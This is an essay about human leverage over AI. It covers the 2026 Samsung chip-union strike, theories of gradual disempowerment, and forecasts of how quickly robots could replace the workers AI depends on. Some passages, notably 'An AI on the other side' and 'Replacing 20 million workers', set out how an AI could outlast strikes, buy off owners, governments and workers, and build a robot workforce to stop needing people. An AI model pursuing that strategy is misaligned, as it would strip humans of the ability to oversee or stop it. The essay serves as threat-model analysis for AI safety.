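The government could have stopped the strike. Reuters (2026) reported that South Korea's prime minister threatened emergency arbitration, which bans a strike for 30 days. Governments had used this power only four times since 1963, according to The Financial News (2026), and the current government was friendly to unions. But Samsung accounts for almost 23 percent of the country's exports, which gave the government a reason to intervene.

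### What the workers won

Hours before the strike was due to begin, the labor minister mediated a deal. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval* sets out the terms. For ten years, Samsung will put 10.5 percent of its chip division's operating profit into a new uncapped bonus, on top of the existing capped one. Samsung will pay the new bonus only if the division earns 200 trillion won a year until 2028, and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. The bonus is paid in shares, and workers must keep a third of them for one year and another third for two. Wages also rise by 6.2 percent on average.

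Reports put the bonus pool at 10.5 to 12 percent of profit, less than management had offered for 2026 alone, so the strike threat mainly won a longer commitment. The Next Web's *Samsung wants its union back at the table* had described the dispute as a fight over putting the bonus formula in writing. The workers faced a version of the commitment problem, and they dealt with it by binding Samsung to an agreement while the shortage of memory chips gave them leverage. This works because a court can enforce the agreement.

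Samsung may need these workers much less before the agreement ends, if it meets its 2030 target for unmanned fabs. Samsung (2026) announced a wider plan for AI-driven factories in February, before the union called the strike. Wccftech reported after the deal that about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, had joined a data-sharing system that helps them diagnose faults without visiting the fab. The bonus formula may also weaken workers' resistance to automation, because the pool is a fixed share of profit and workers who kept their jobs could each receive more if robots replaced their colleagues.

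The deal also divided the workforce. Memory workers could expect an average of about $367,000 for 2026, according to The Investor. Workers in the foundry and chip design units would get about $104,000, and those who make phones and appliances about $4,000. The deal was approved by 81 percent of voters in the largest union, where most members work in the chip division, but rejected by 79 percent in the other union that voted. By early June the largest union had lost almost 18,000 members and its majority. 류 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진* that workers applied in November to register a seventh union at Samsung.

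Some solidarity survived. In October the largest union asked its members whether to seek better bonuses for loss-making chip units, which could change what other units received. *삼성전자 초기업노조, DS '적자 패널티' 개선안 가결⋯찬성률 81%* (황, 2026) reports that 26,947 of 33,256 voters were in favor. Memory workers cast 13,517 of the votes, so even if all 6,309 votes against came from them, more than half of the memory workers who voted supported a change that might cost them money.

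### An AI on the other side

An AI could prepare for a strike as Samsung did, by stocking up on chips and protecting the supplies it needed most. It could wait out a strike at a chip factory much longer than Samsung's customers could. A strike by power workers would hurt it far sooner, but many countries restrict such strikes because homes and hospitals need electricity too.

Samsung's workers had protections that might not exist in such a conflict. The court limited their strike but upheld their right to hold one. They could also look for other jobs, and the union's chairman said about 200 employees had left for SK Hynix in four months. If one AI controlled the whole chip industry, unhappy workers would have no rival employer to go to.

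They were also trying to get a share of the money AI was bringing in, not to stop AI, and they will now earn far more if the AI boom continues. SK Hynix's production workers agreed in September to take half of their bonuses in shares (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*), so they too have a growing stake in their employer's success. Asking a memory worker to stop making chips for a dangerous AI could mean asking them to give up several years' salary. An AI trying to keep its workers could offer similar terms.

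The dispute is good evidence that chip workers can organize quickly and win money from an employer that needs them, but much weaker evidence that they would use the same power against AI.

### Owners and governments

Like technicians, company owners and governments could withhold things an AI needs, but they have different reasons to hesitate. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Who | What they could withhold | How soon it would affect an AI | Why they might not do it |
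|---|---|---|---|
| Power workers | Electricity | Hours to weeks | They would cut off homes and hospitals |
| Data center technicians | Repairs | Weeks to a year for cooling, years for servers | They might lose their jobs |
| Fab workers | New chips | Weeks to months for growth, years for existing copies | Their bonuses depend on chip sales |
| Company owners | Use of the computers | Minutes, if they still control the switches | They would lose their profits |
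| Governments | Legal permission to operate | Hours to years, depending on enforcement | They want tax revenue and fear falling behind other countries |

Owners could act fastest, but they also profit most directly from AI. One group of Samsung shareholders objected even to sharing the gains with workers and planned to challenge the bonuses in court.

Governments also have a financial stake in AI. In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix together could owe more than 100 trillion won in corporate tax for 2026. In May a senior presidential adviser suggested paying citizens a dividend from the AI boom, and South Korean share prices fell by as much as 5.1 percent that day. The adviser explained that he meant to use revenue from existing taxes, and the market closed at a record the next day. A government that wanted to restrict AI would have to withstand much larger and longer-lasting losses than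 that one-day fall.

An AI could take advantage of these differences without deceiving anyone. It could offer owners profits, governments tax revenue and the most important workers large bonuses. Everyone else might object, but they could withhold little that the AI needs.

### When nobody needs the labor

People would have even less leverage if AI did nearly all the work. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht considers what would then happen to democracy and the welfare state. The bleakest view is that both are a "thin veneer" over ordinary people's power to strike or rebel, and would not last long without that power. The most hopeful view is that societies would share their wealth anyway. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, points out that welfare and charity have grown for centuries.

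Leicht expects institutions to keep working for some years out of habit, then slowly decay. Most taxpayers today can imagine losing their jobs and needing help, but the owners of a fully automated economy could not, and they might begin to wonder why they should support everyone else. By then, nobody would have the leverage to make them continue. Leicht's example is American foreign aid. The United States cut it even though it cost little, and the recipients had no way to defend it.

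Pensions are a difficulty for this argument, because retired people can't strike but rich democracies still spend heavily on them. Leicht could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to retire, while the owners of AI would never expect to need welfare. But retired people also vote, which doesn't require a job. Leicht also accepts that welfare kept growing while armies became smaller and more technological, a change that presumably made rebellion harder.

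In AI Frontiers, Damon Binder makes a similar argument about the state. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. A government with automated factories and weapons would not need them for either. Binder compares it to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore their people and often do.

Oil states vary a great deal, however. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Some Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens, though they give them few political rights. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. These cases suggest that people can live well under a government that depends on them less, but they don't show whether that would hold in a fully automated state, which, unlike Norway, wouldn't need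 its citizens' work or taxes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to society as a whole. Companies replace their workers and then their managers, AI-made content increasingly shapes culture, and governments hand over administration to AI. As each of these institutions needs people less, it responds to them less, and the changes reinforce one another. None of this requires an AI to plan a takeover. The paper cites an earlier account in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and people then die. Such an economy would also have ended AI's dependence on human workers.

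Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out conflict and collective action, because real people would resist and could slow or reverse the process. The growth of Samsung's union supports this objection, since membership rose twelvefold in seven months once workers saw what SK Hynix was paying. But the workers were fighting over how to divide the gains from AI, and none of their main demands would have slowed its spread.

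Another reply is that people could protect themselves through politics. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That is an advantage over having only the power to strike. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep responding to voters they no longer needed, so the vote would be most useful if people used it early.

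### Acting in time

People can't threaten to stop work over a conflict they haven't noticed. Samsung's workers had an unusually clear grievance because they could compare their bonuses with SK Hynix's. A gradual loss of control to AI might never give workers such a clear comparison. Leicht warns that if institutions decay slowly, there may be few signs of trouble until it is too late to restore them. Workers would find it even harder to organize against an AI that paid well and kept its promises.

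Workers would also have to agree to stop, often across several companies. Suppose the workers at each of the three makers of stacked memory have a 30 percent chance of agreeing to stop. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three stop is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If only Samsung's workers stopped, SK Hynix and Micron could charge more for their chips, and SK Hynix's workers, who receive a tenth of its profit, would then earn more. Agreement should be easier at a company without competitors, such as ASML, where the workers would only have to persuade one another.

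Agreement between countries may be harder still. Binder thinks that even if the United States and China both gave up full automation, they would have to stop every other country from adopting it. Any country that automated fully would soon be far richer than the rest, and he expects "someone would say yes".

Organizing and bargaining take time. Samsung's workers needed seven months to build their union and five months to win a deal, even with a clear grievance and legal protection. People in a conflict with an AI might have less time, especially if robots were already learning to do their jobs.

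Finally, people would have to accept the loss of services they rely on. A threat to shut down the whole grid for a month would be hard to believe, because the people making it would lose refrigeration, phones and probably running water. An AI with its own power plant might wait for them to give up. A threat to disconnect only the data centers that run the AI would be more credible, because people would lose less. Carrying out that threat would do more harm if hospitals, banks and waterworks came to depend on those data centers, so they could make it more credible by staying able to operate without AI.

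## How soon robots could take over the work

Workers' threats to stop work lose their force once robots can do the same jobs. Robots already do a few of these jobs in data centers and on power grids, usually with people supervising. Forecasts of when robots could do all of these jobs range from within ten years to never.

### Robots as data center technicians

Meta is testing robots on some of the repairs that keep its servers running. Wired reported the trials after interviewing current and former Meta workers, and TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes Wired's findings. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots on network cables at a campus in Altoona, Iowa. At the Prometheus data center in Ohio, other machines reseat components, pulling a part out and pushing it back in to restore the connection. Meta is also trying a robotic arm that turns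 servers off and on.

An AI can restart most servers through software, so it would gain more from robots that handle cables and parts. A robot that can reseat parts already makes some of the movements needed to replace them, though it would also have to fetch the right spare.

Meta's robots are slower than its technicians, and people still supervise them. One worker told Wired that if robots learned to swap cables well, they might one day take over as much as 80 percent of the work in some jobs. That is one person's guess about an unfinished system, and it doesn't mean 80 percent of technicians would lose their jobs. According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, a Meta spokesperson replied that skilled workers are scarce and "we need more workers, not fewer".

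Robots could take over most of the work at Meta's sites without reducing the number of technicians it needs. If they did 80 percent of the work at every site and Meta had five times as many sites, it would need as many technicians as before. An AI trying to manage without people would still need someone at every site to do the other 20 percent.

The robots have basic limitations. Meta's inventory robots struggle with corners and loose cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers have to move some machines between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require, so the hardware that matters most to AI is among the hardest for them to maintain. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told Wired that there had been many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable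 working solution".

Owners could make the work easier for robots instead of waiting for better ones. Robotics and Automation News reported that SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, had developed a server rack without cables, so that robots can install servers and swap faulty ones. Microsoft has taken the harder approach with a research robot that uses cameras to find its way around cables that bend and move. The robot handles transceivers, the small plugs that connect network cables to equipment.

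Owners could redesign data centers for robots quite quickly. If they replace their accelerators every five to seven years, they could switch to racks that suit robots over about the same period. Power plants and mines last for decades, so robots there would have to work with old equipment for much longer.

Robots are starting to help with construction too. Ticong (2026) reported in *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* that 72-ton robots are helping to build solar power for Meta's Hyperion data center. They look nothing like people, and a building site may need many such machines for every humanoid robot.

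### Robots on the power grid

The largest known order of robots for this kind of work comes from State Grid, which runs the electricity network in most of China. It planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, according to Yang's *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run*. Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* gives the budget for each type of robot. The average costs in the table are those budgets divided by the number of robots.

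| Type of robot | Number | Budget (yuan) | Average cost (yuan) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Inspecting substations and power lines |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Handling equipment and responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Working on live power lines |

Each humanoid would cost roughly $735,000, more than 50 times the price of the cheapest well-known model, Unitree's child-sized G1. A robot evidently has to be very different from the G1 to work safely on a live power line.

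The inspection robots are much closer to covering their costs. A human inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, and by official estimates a robot could save 500,000 to 800,000. To save that much, it would have to replace about two inspectors or prevent some expensive faults.

Robots have made the most progress in inspection. Li Wenfang (2026) reported that Guangdong's grid company uses more than 10,000 drones, which fly about 500,000 missions a year. Each drone flies only about once a week on average, so the company could inspect much more without buying another one. In one district of Guangzhou, robots have replaced more than 80 percent of repetitive inspection work, according to Yicai's *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (2026).

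Repairs are harder for robots. Yicai describes live-line work, complicated maintenance and sudden faults as the technical dividing line, because a robot has to control its force precisely and one wrong movement could damage equipment or injure someone. Government policy lists durability among the problems researchers still need to solve. In November, Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) showed a robot working on a live 10,000-volt line with millimeter accuracy. Robots can do some of this work, but a single job doesn't show how often they succeed or how much help they need.

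Robots are becoming able to inspect equipment before they can repair it, which is a problem for an AI without human workers. A robot dog could find an overheating transformer and alert the AI to the coming power failure, but the AI would still need another machine to replace the transformer.

### What the new humanoids do

Manufacturers are making far more humanoid robots than they were a year ago, but counts of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of almost 25,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. The counts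 may differ because they use different definitions of a humanoid.

Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the latest growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of the year, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and data collection, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together took about 4,000 robots, many of them in pilot projects.

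Shipment figures also don't show how many robots still work a year later. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot describes long-term maintenance as an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype or setting up a production line. Greeting visitors for a few hours a day is also a poor test of how a robot would hold up in a mine.

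### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree less about AI's intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough good robot bodies to use them. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are held back more by bad brains than by bad bodies. She believes the same was true of self-driving cars.

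Engineers can test whether a robot's body is good enough for a job by having a skilled person control it. If the operator can do the job, the robot lacks only the intelligence to do it on its own. Damon Binder notes in AI Frontiers that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines.

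These examples support Cotra's view, but only for some jobs. A surgical robot works in a clean room on a patient who lies still, with technicians nearby to maintain it, and would be no use in a crawl space. Nobody seems to have tried the test across the whole AI production stack, although it would be a fairly easy way to settle part of the disagreement.

If Cotra is right, a software update could turn tens of thousands of existing humanoids into useful workers within days. If Lee is right, most of them would never be much use, and manufacturers would have to start again with better designs.

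#### Touch

Lee's main doubt about robot bodies is their hands. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels. If so, AI developers can't collect the data needed to teach a robot the same skill.

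Collier also gave the usual reply that robots may not need to copy humans. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but lidar and radar make up for it. A robot hand could likewise combine simple pressure sensors with infrared ones. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This shows that a good brain can do a lot even with a crude hand, though the amputees usually had a natural hand to help.

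Lee accepts some of this. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. In his view, then, robots' poor sense of touch is a smaller obstacle than their cost and unreliability.

#### Repairs

A human body can work for decades. Lee says a robot would not be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out.

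Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and another robot needs 20 hours to fix it. The fleet would spend a sixth of its time on repairs, which is tolerable if parts are cheap. If each repair took 200 hours, the robots would spend two-thirds of their time repairing one another. An AI might accept that for a small outpost, but it would need three times as many robots as it would if they never needed repairs.

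Lee cites Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years before the conversation, he saw the robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects they needed too much maintenance for a business with thin profit margins.

Lee's objection is a fair warning about robots that have to earn a profit. An AI trying to stop depending on people might pay for unprofitable robots, as countries pay for armies. But it would have to find the money and explain the purchase, so the lack of profit would still slow it down while people controlled the economy.

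#### The last 1 percent

Lee expects companies to prefer specialized machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, because they are cheaper and easier to repair than humanoids. These machines would do 95 to 99 percent of a job, and a person would do the rest, such as carrying the parts over or fixing the arm. He recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

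Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the rest, and she compares them to language models. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but coding, conversation and essay writing all improved at about the same time, once developers trained models on a very wide range of text. If training on many physical tasks works as well, AI wouldn't need a separate breakthrough for every odd job in a mine.

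Binder responds differently to the problem of the last 1 percent. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This is a good answer to the claim that a few unautomated tasks would prevent rapid growth. But it doesn't help an AI whose workers have all died or walked out, because the whole system could stop if nobody did the one task that only people can do. Lee could therefore be right that AI needs people even if industry grew enormously.

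#### What would change their minds

Lee and Cotra would both watch the number of humanoid robots. Lee told Cotra that a rapid takeoff, even of robots that "are not amazing", would be a sign that he was wrong. A near-quadrupling of shipments in a year looks like such a takeoff. But Lee also wanted to see robots take over a growing share of jobs while becoming cheaper and easier to repair, and robots performing in parks are little evidence of that.

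Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robotic hands are improving and how many robots companies make. If hands are still bad, she wants to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, nobody has to invent one, and the remaining problem is making it cheaply.

### How many robots factories could make

Suppose engineers solved these problems tomorrow. Software can spread in a day, but every robot needs a factory and parts. Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimated how long this would take in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

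Companies made an estimated 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. That trend can't be relied on to last, because it began from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. If companies ship 50,000 in 2026, as Counterpoint projects, output will have doubled about every seven months from 2025 to 2026. Production of older types of robot grows much more slowly. Output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, takes around eight years to double.

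#### The shortage of gears

Most parts would not hold production back. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoid robots would need less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint.

Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and four reducers of another type, common in elbows. Factories make about three million planetary reducers and two million of the other type a year, so each supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as were made in 2025, but building them would leave no reducers of either type for other customers.

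Better hands could lower the number of humanoids that can be built from the supply of reducers. The latest version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand. If most manufacturers chose hands this complex, each robot could need three times as many reducers, and the same supply would make fewer than 170,000 humanoids. The better hands Lee calls for would then limit the number of robots as well as delay them.

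The limit should rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips and don't require a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, output could grow 10 to 30 times.

#### Factories and wartime

The first delay would be building new factories. Under great pressure, a Chinese company could build one in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, but converting an American car plant might take only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a small number of workers compared with the world's car industry, so hiring them should be easier than getting enough gears for the robots.

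Denain and Rivière also studied how production growth changed when governments suddenly needed a complex product. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value.

Production of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. They estimate that a wartime effort would raise this factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, or a doubling every five to seven months or so. For humanoids, they first assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months, which still gives 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Three more years of growth at the wartime rate would take production to between 10 and 30 million a year.

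They think the shortage of gears and factories would keep the real number lower. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Making more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

Ordinary market forecasts are much lower. IDC (2026) expects shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, and Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia thinks shipments could pass one million a year by the early 2030s. These forecasts don't assume that robots suddenly learn to do most manual work.

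Denain and Rivière acknowledge that Epoch's ranges mostly leave out robots that build robots, and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. The omission is reasonable for the first year or two, when there would be too few capable robots to matter. After that, robots could build factories and make gears, so Epoch's numbers could be much too low for the 2030s.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

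Binder's estimate starts where Epoch's stops, with AI already able to do all the mental and physical work people do. He estimates that the economy could then reproduce itself fast enough to double physical output about once a year.

In the simplest model, one kind of capital makes more of itself. Suppose it produces 0.8 of its own value each year and loses 0.1 to wear. If all the output becomes new capital and starts work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year (ln 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.99).

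Capital grows more slowly if new units start work only at the end of each year. In that case, 100 units become 170 after one year and 289 after two, so doubling takes about 1.3 years. Consumption slows growth far more. Binder says people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. In the one-sector example, that would leave 0.16 units a year to invest for each unit of capital, or 0.06 after wear, and the stock would take almost 12 years to double.

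People can't simply invest more today, because there would be no one to staff new factories. In Binder's scenario, the economy could make its own workers to staff them, so people would invest more.

#### From one sector to 402

In a real economy, building a factory takes steel, electricity, machine tools and many other things, and each of the industries that supply them needs the others. Economists record these links in *input-output tables*, which show what every industry buys from every other. Binder used the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, along with records of the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

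In this larger calculation, each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, replace what wears out and supply equipment for expansion. If robot factories grew faster than steel mills, they would soon run out of steel. The mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. His method gives a doubling time of about a year when applied to the 2017 tables.

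Binder tested several changes. Construction delays raise the economy's doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months. If it stops burning fossil fuels and pays today's prices for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, doubling takes closer to two years than one.

Robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the result. This partly answers Lee's worry about repairs, because a robot that lasts a tenth as long needs replacing ten times as often, which should slow growth no more than making it ten times as expensive. Durability would then matter much less to an economy that made robots by the million than to a company deciding whether to buy one, as long as robots could do the repairs.

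#### What the estimate assumes

Wassily Leontief invented the method behind Binder's calculation. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. But Binder is forecasting an economy that has never existed, whereas Leontief was forecasting one much like the economy he had measured, with human workers in it.

His estimate depends completely on robots being able to do every necessary job. He argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also control machines, and that the machines are already good enough. Lee rejects the second claim. The tables couldn't show whether some jobs still needed human hands, because they record what industries buy, not the movements their workers make.

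Other assumptions make the estimate too conservative. It assumes the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around human workers and their wages, and it leaves out new inventions. An economy full of capable AIs would probably develop better methods and new technology.

Binder expects total production to take several years to double after the robots arrive, rather than doubling every year from the start, because the economy would begin with very few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. This is somewhat faster than Epoch expects, but Binder assumes that investors would redirect a large part of the economy to making robots.

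### Forethought's doubling times

Forethought also estimates that robots could double in about a year, and uses two methods to get there.

The first estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their equipment and buildings. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all that output were more equipment and buildings, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks highly capable AI managers could make the same factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

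Forethought also estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. Forethought then raises the estimate to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require new factories and building them quickly is expensive. Accounting for cheaper AI labor lowers it to about a year.

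| | Binder | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| What doubles | Output of a fully automated economy | Robots and other machines |
| Doubling time | About a year, or under two with construction delays | About a year, with low confidence |
| Main data | 402 US industries in 2017 | US manufacturing in 2022, and the price of a humanoid |
| What robots can do | All the physical work the economy needs | All the physical work people do |
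| How well AI runs the factories | Same methods as in 2017 | 2 to 4 times as productively, in the first method |

The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought thanks Binder for helping to suggest its first method and both assume that the robots already work. Forethought's wording also varies. In one place it says that the first doublings, after adjusting for real-world conditions, would probably take "a few years". By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

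Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because manufacturers get better with practice. Across the economy, costs have halved for roughly every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern and started with a doubling time of a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years, instead of the nine it would take at a constant doubling time. Such a long run of improvement is speculative, but even the first few doublings would matter a lot to an AI that needed millions of robots.

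### Replacing 20 million workers

These estimates let us calculate how long an AI would need to build a robot workforce. If it had to replace 20 million people, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions, it would need between 5 and 20 million robots. A robot that never slept could do the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, but a slower one that often needed charging or repairs might replace only one.

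The table shows how many years of production that would take if every humanoid went to this work. The last column shows the largest fleet each rate could sustain if robots wore out after five years.

| Humanoids made per year | Source of the rate | Years to make 5 million | Years to make 20 million | Largest lasting fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Counterpoint's projection for 2026 | 100 | 400 | 250,000 |
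| 500,000 | Epoch's current parts ceiling | 10 | 40 | 2.5 million |
| 1.5 million | Epoch, clearly achievable by end of 2030 | 3.3 | 13 | 7.5 million |
| 3 million | Epoch, clearly achievable by end of 2030 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 15 million |
| 5 million | Epoch, plausible by end of 2030 | 1 | 4 | 25 million |
| 10 million | Epoch, plausible by end of 2030 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 million |

If today's supply of parts limits production, the AI would never have enough robots, because the first ones would wear out long before it had 5 million. If 3 million robots were built each year, it could maintain a fleet of 15 million, which would be enough if each robot replaced two people but not if each replaced one.

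Epoch's higher production rates would also take three years to reach after demand jumped. At 5 to 10 million robots a year, the AI would have its workforce about three and a half to seven years after the jump. This slightly overstates the wait because it ignores robots made during those first three years. But if the rest of the economy took three-quarters of the robots, collecting enough of them at those rates would take four times as long.

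Robots would be able to take over the work sooner if they could build other robots. If production started at 3 million a year and doubled every year, factories would make 21 million robots in three years (3 million, then 6 million, then 12 million). At a constant 3 million a year, that would take seven years.

An AI would need far fewer robots just to keep existing hardware running. If 300,000 people do that work in the United States, 75,000 to 300,000 robots could replace them, and factories could make that many in two to seven months at the highest rate today's parts supply allows. For this smaller task, what the robots can do is a much bigger obstacle than how many there are.

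### The wait and the build

The time until robots could replace the workers an AI depends on has two parts: the wait until someone develops robots that can do the work, and the time it takes to build enough of them. Epoch, Binder and Forethought estimate only the building time. Cotra and Lee forecast the total, and they disagree mostly about how long development will take.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to at least 100 million cheap, durable robots. His median for the whole process is 50 years, so he seems to expect the prototype to take 30 to 40. Even if Epoch's faster rates cut the building stage to five years, his forecast would fall to about 35 to 45 years, still much longer than Cotra's ten.

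Cotra's forecast of self-sufficient AI by 2036 leaves much less time. If it relies on robots and building takes five years, robots that can do difficult repairs have to arrive by about 2031. But she also allows for other routes, including small biological machines, so her forecast doesn't depend on humanoids alone.

It is easier to predict how long it would take to manufacture enough robots than when robots will be able to do the work. Analysts can count gears and factories, and past wars show how fast industry can expand. To judge when robots will be ready, they have a few pilot projects and the experience of self-driving cars, which took longer than many people expected but did begin to work. Binder similarly argues that a few years' delay in the spread of AI hardly matters when nobody knows whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

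The two periods can also overlap. Companies are already building robot factories and ordering gears for humanoids that mostly entertain people and collect data. If those robots need only better software to do useful work, much of the robot workforce could be built before anyone knows how to use it. If they need better hands, having the factories and suppliers in place would still save time, but companies would have to scrap the robots.
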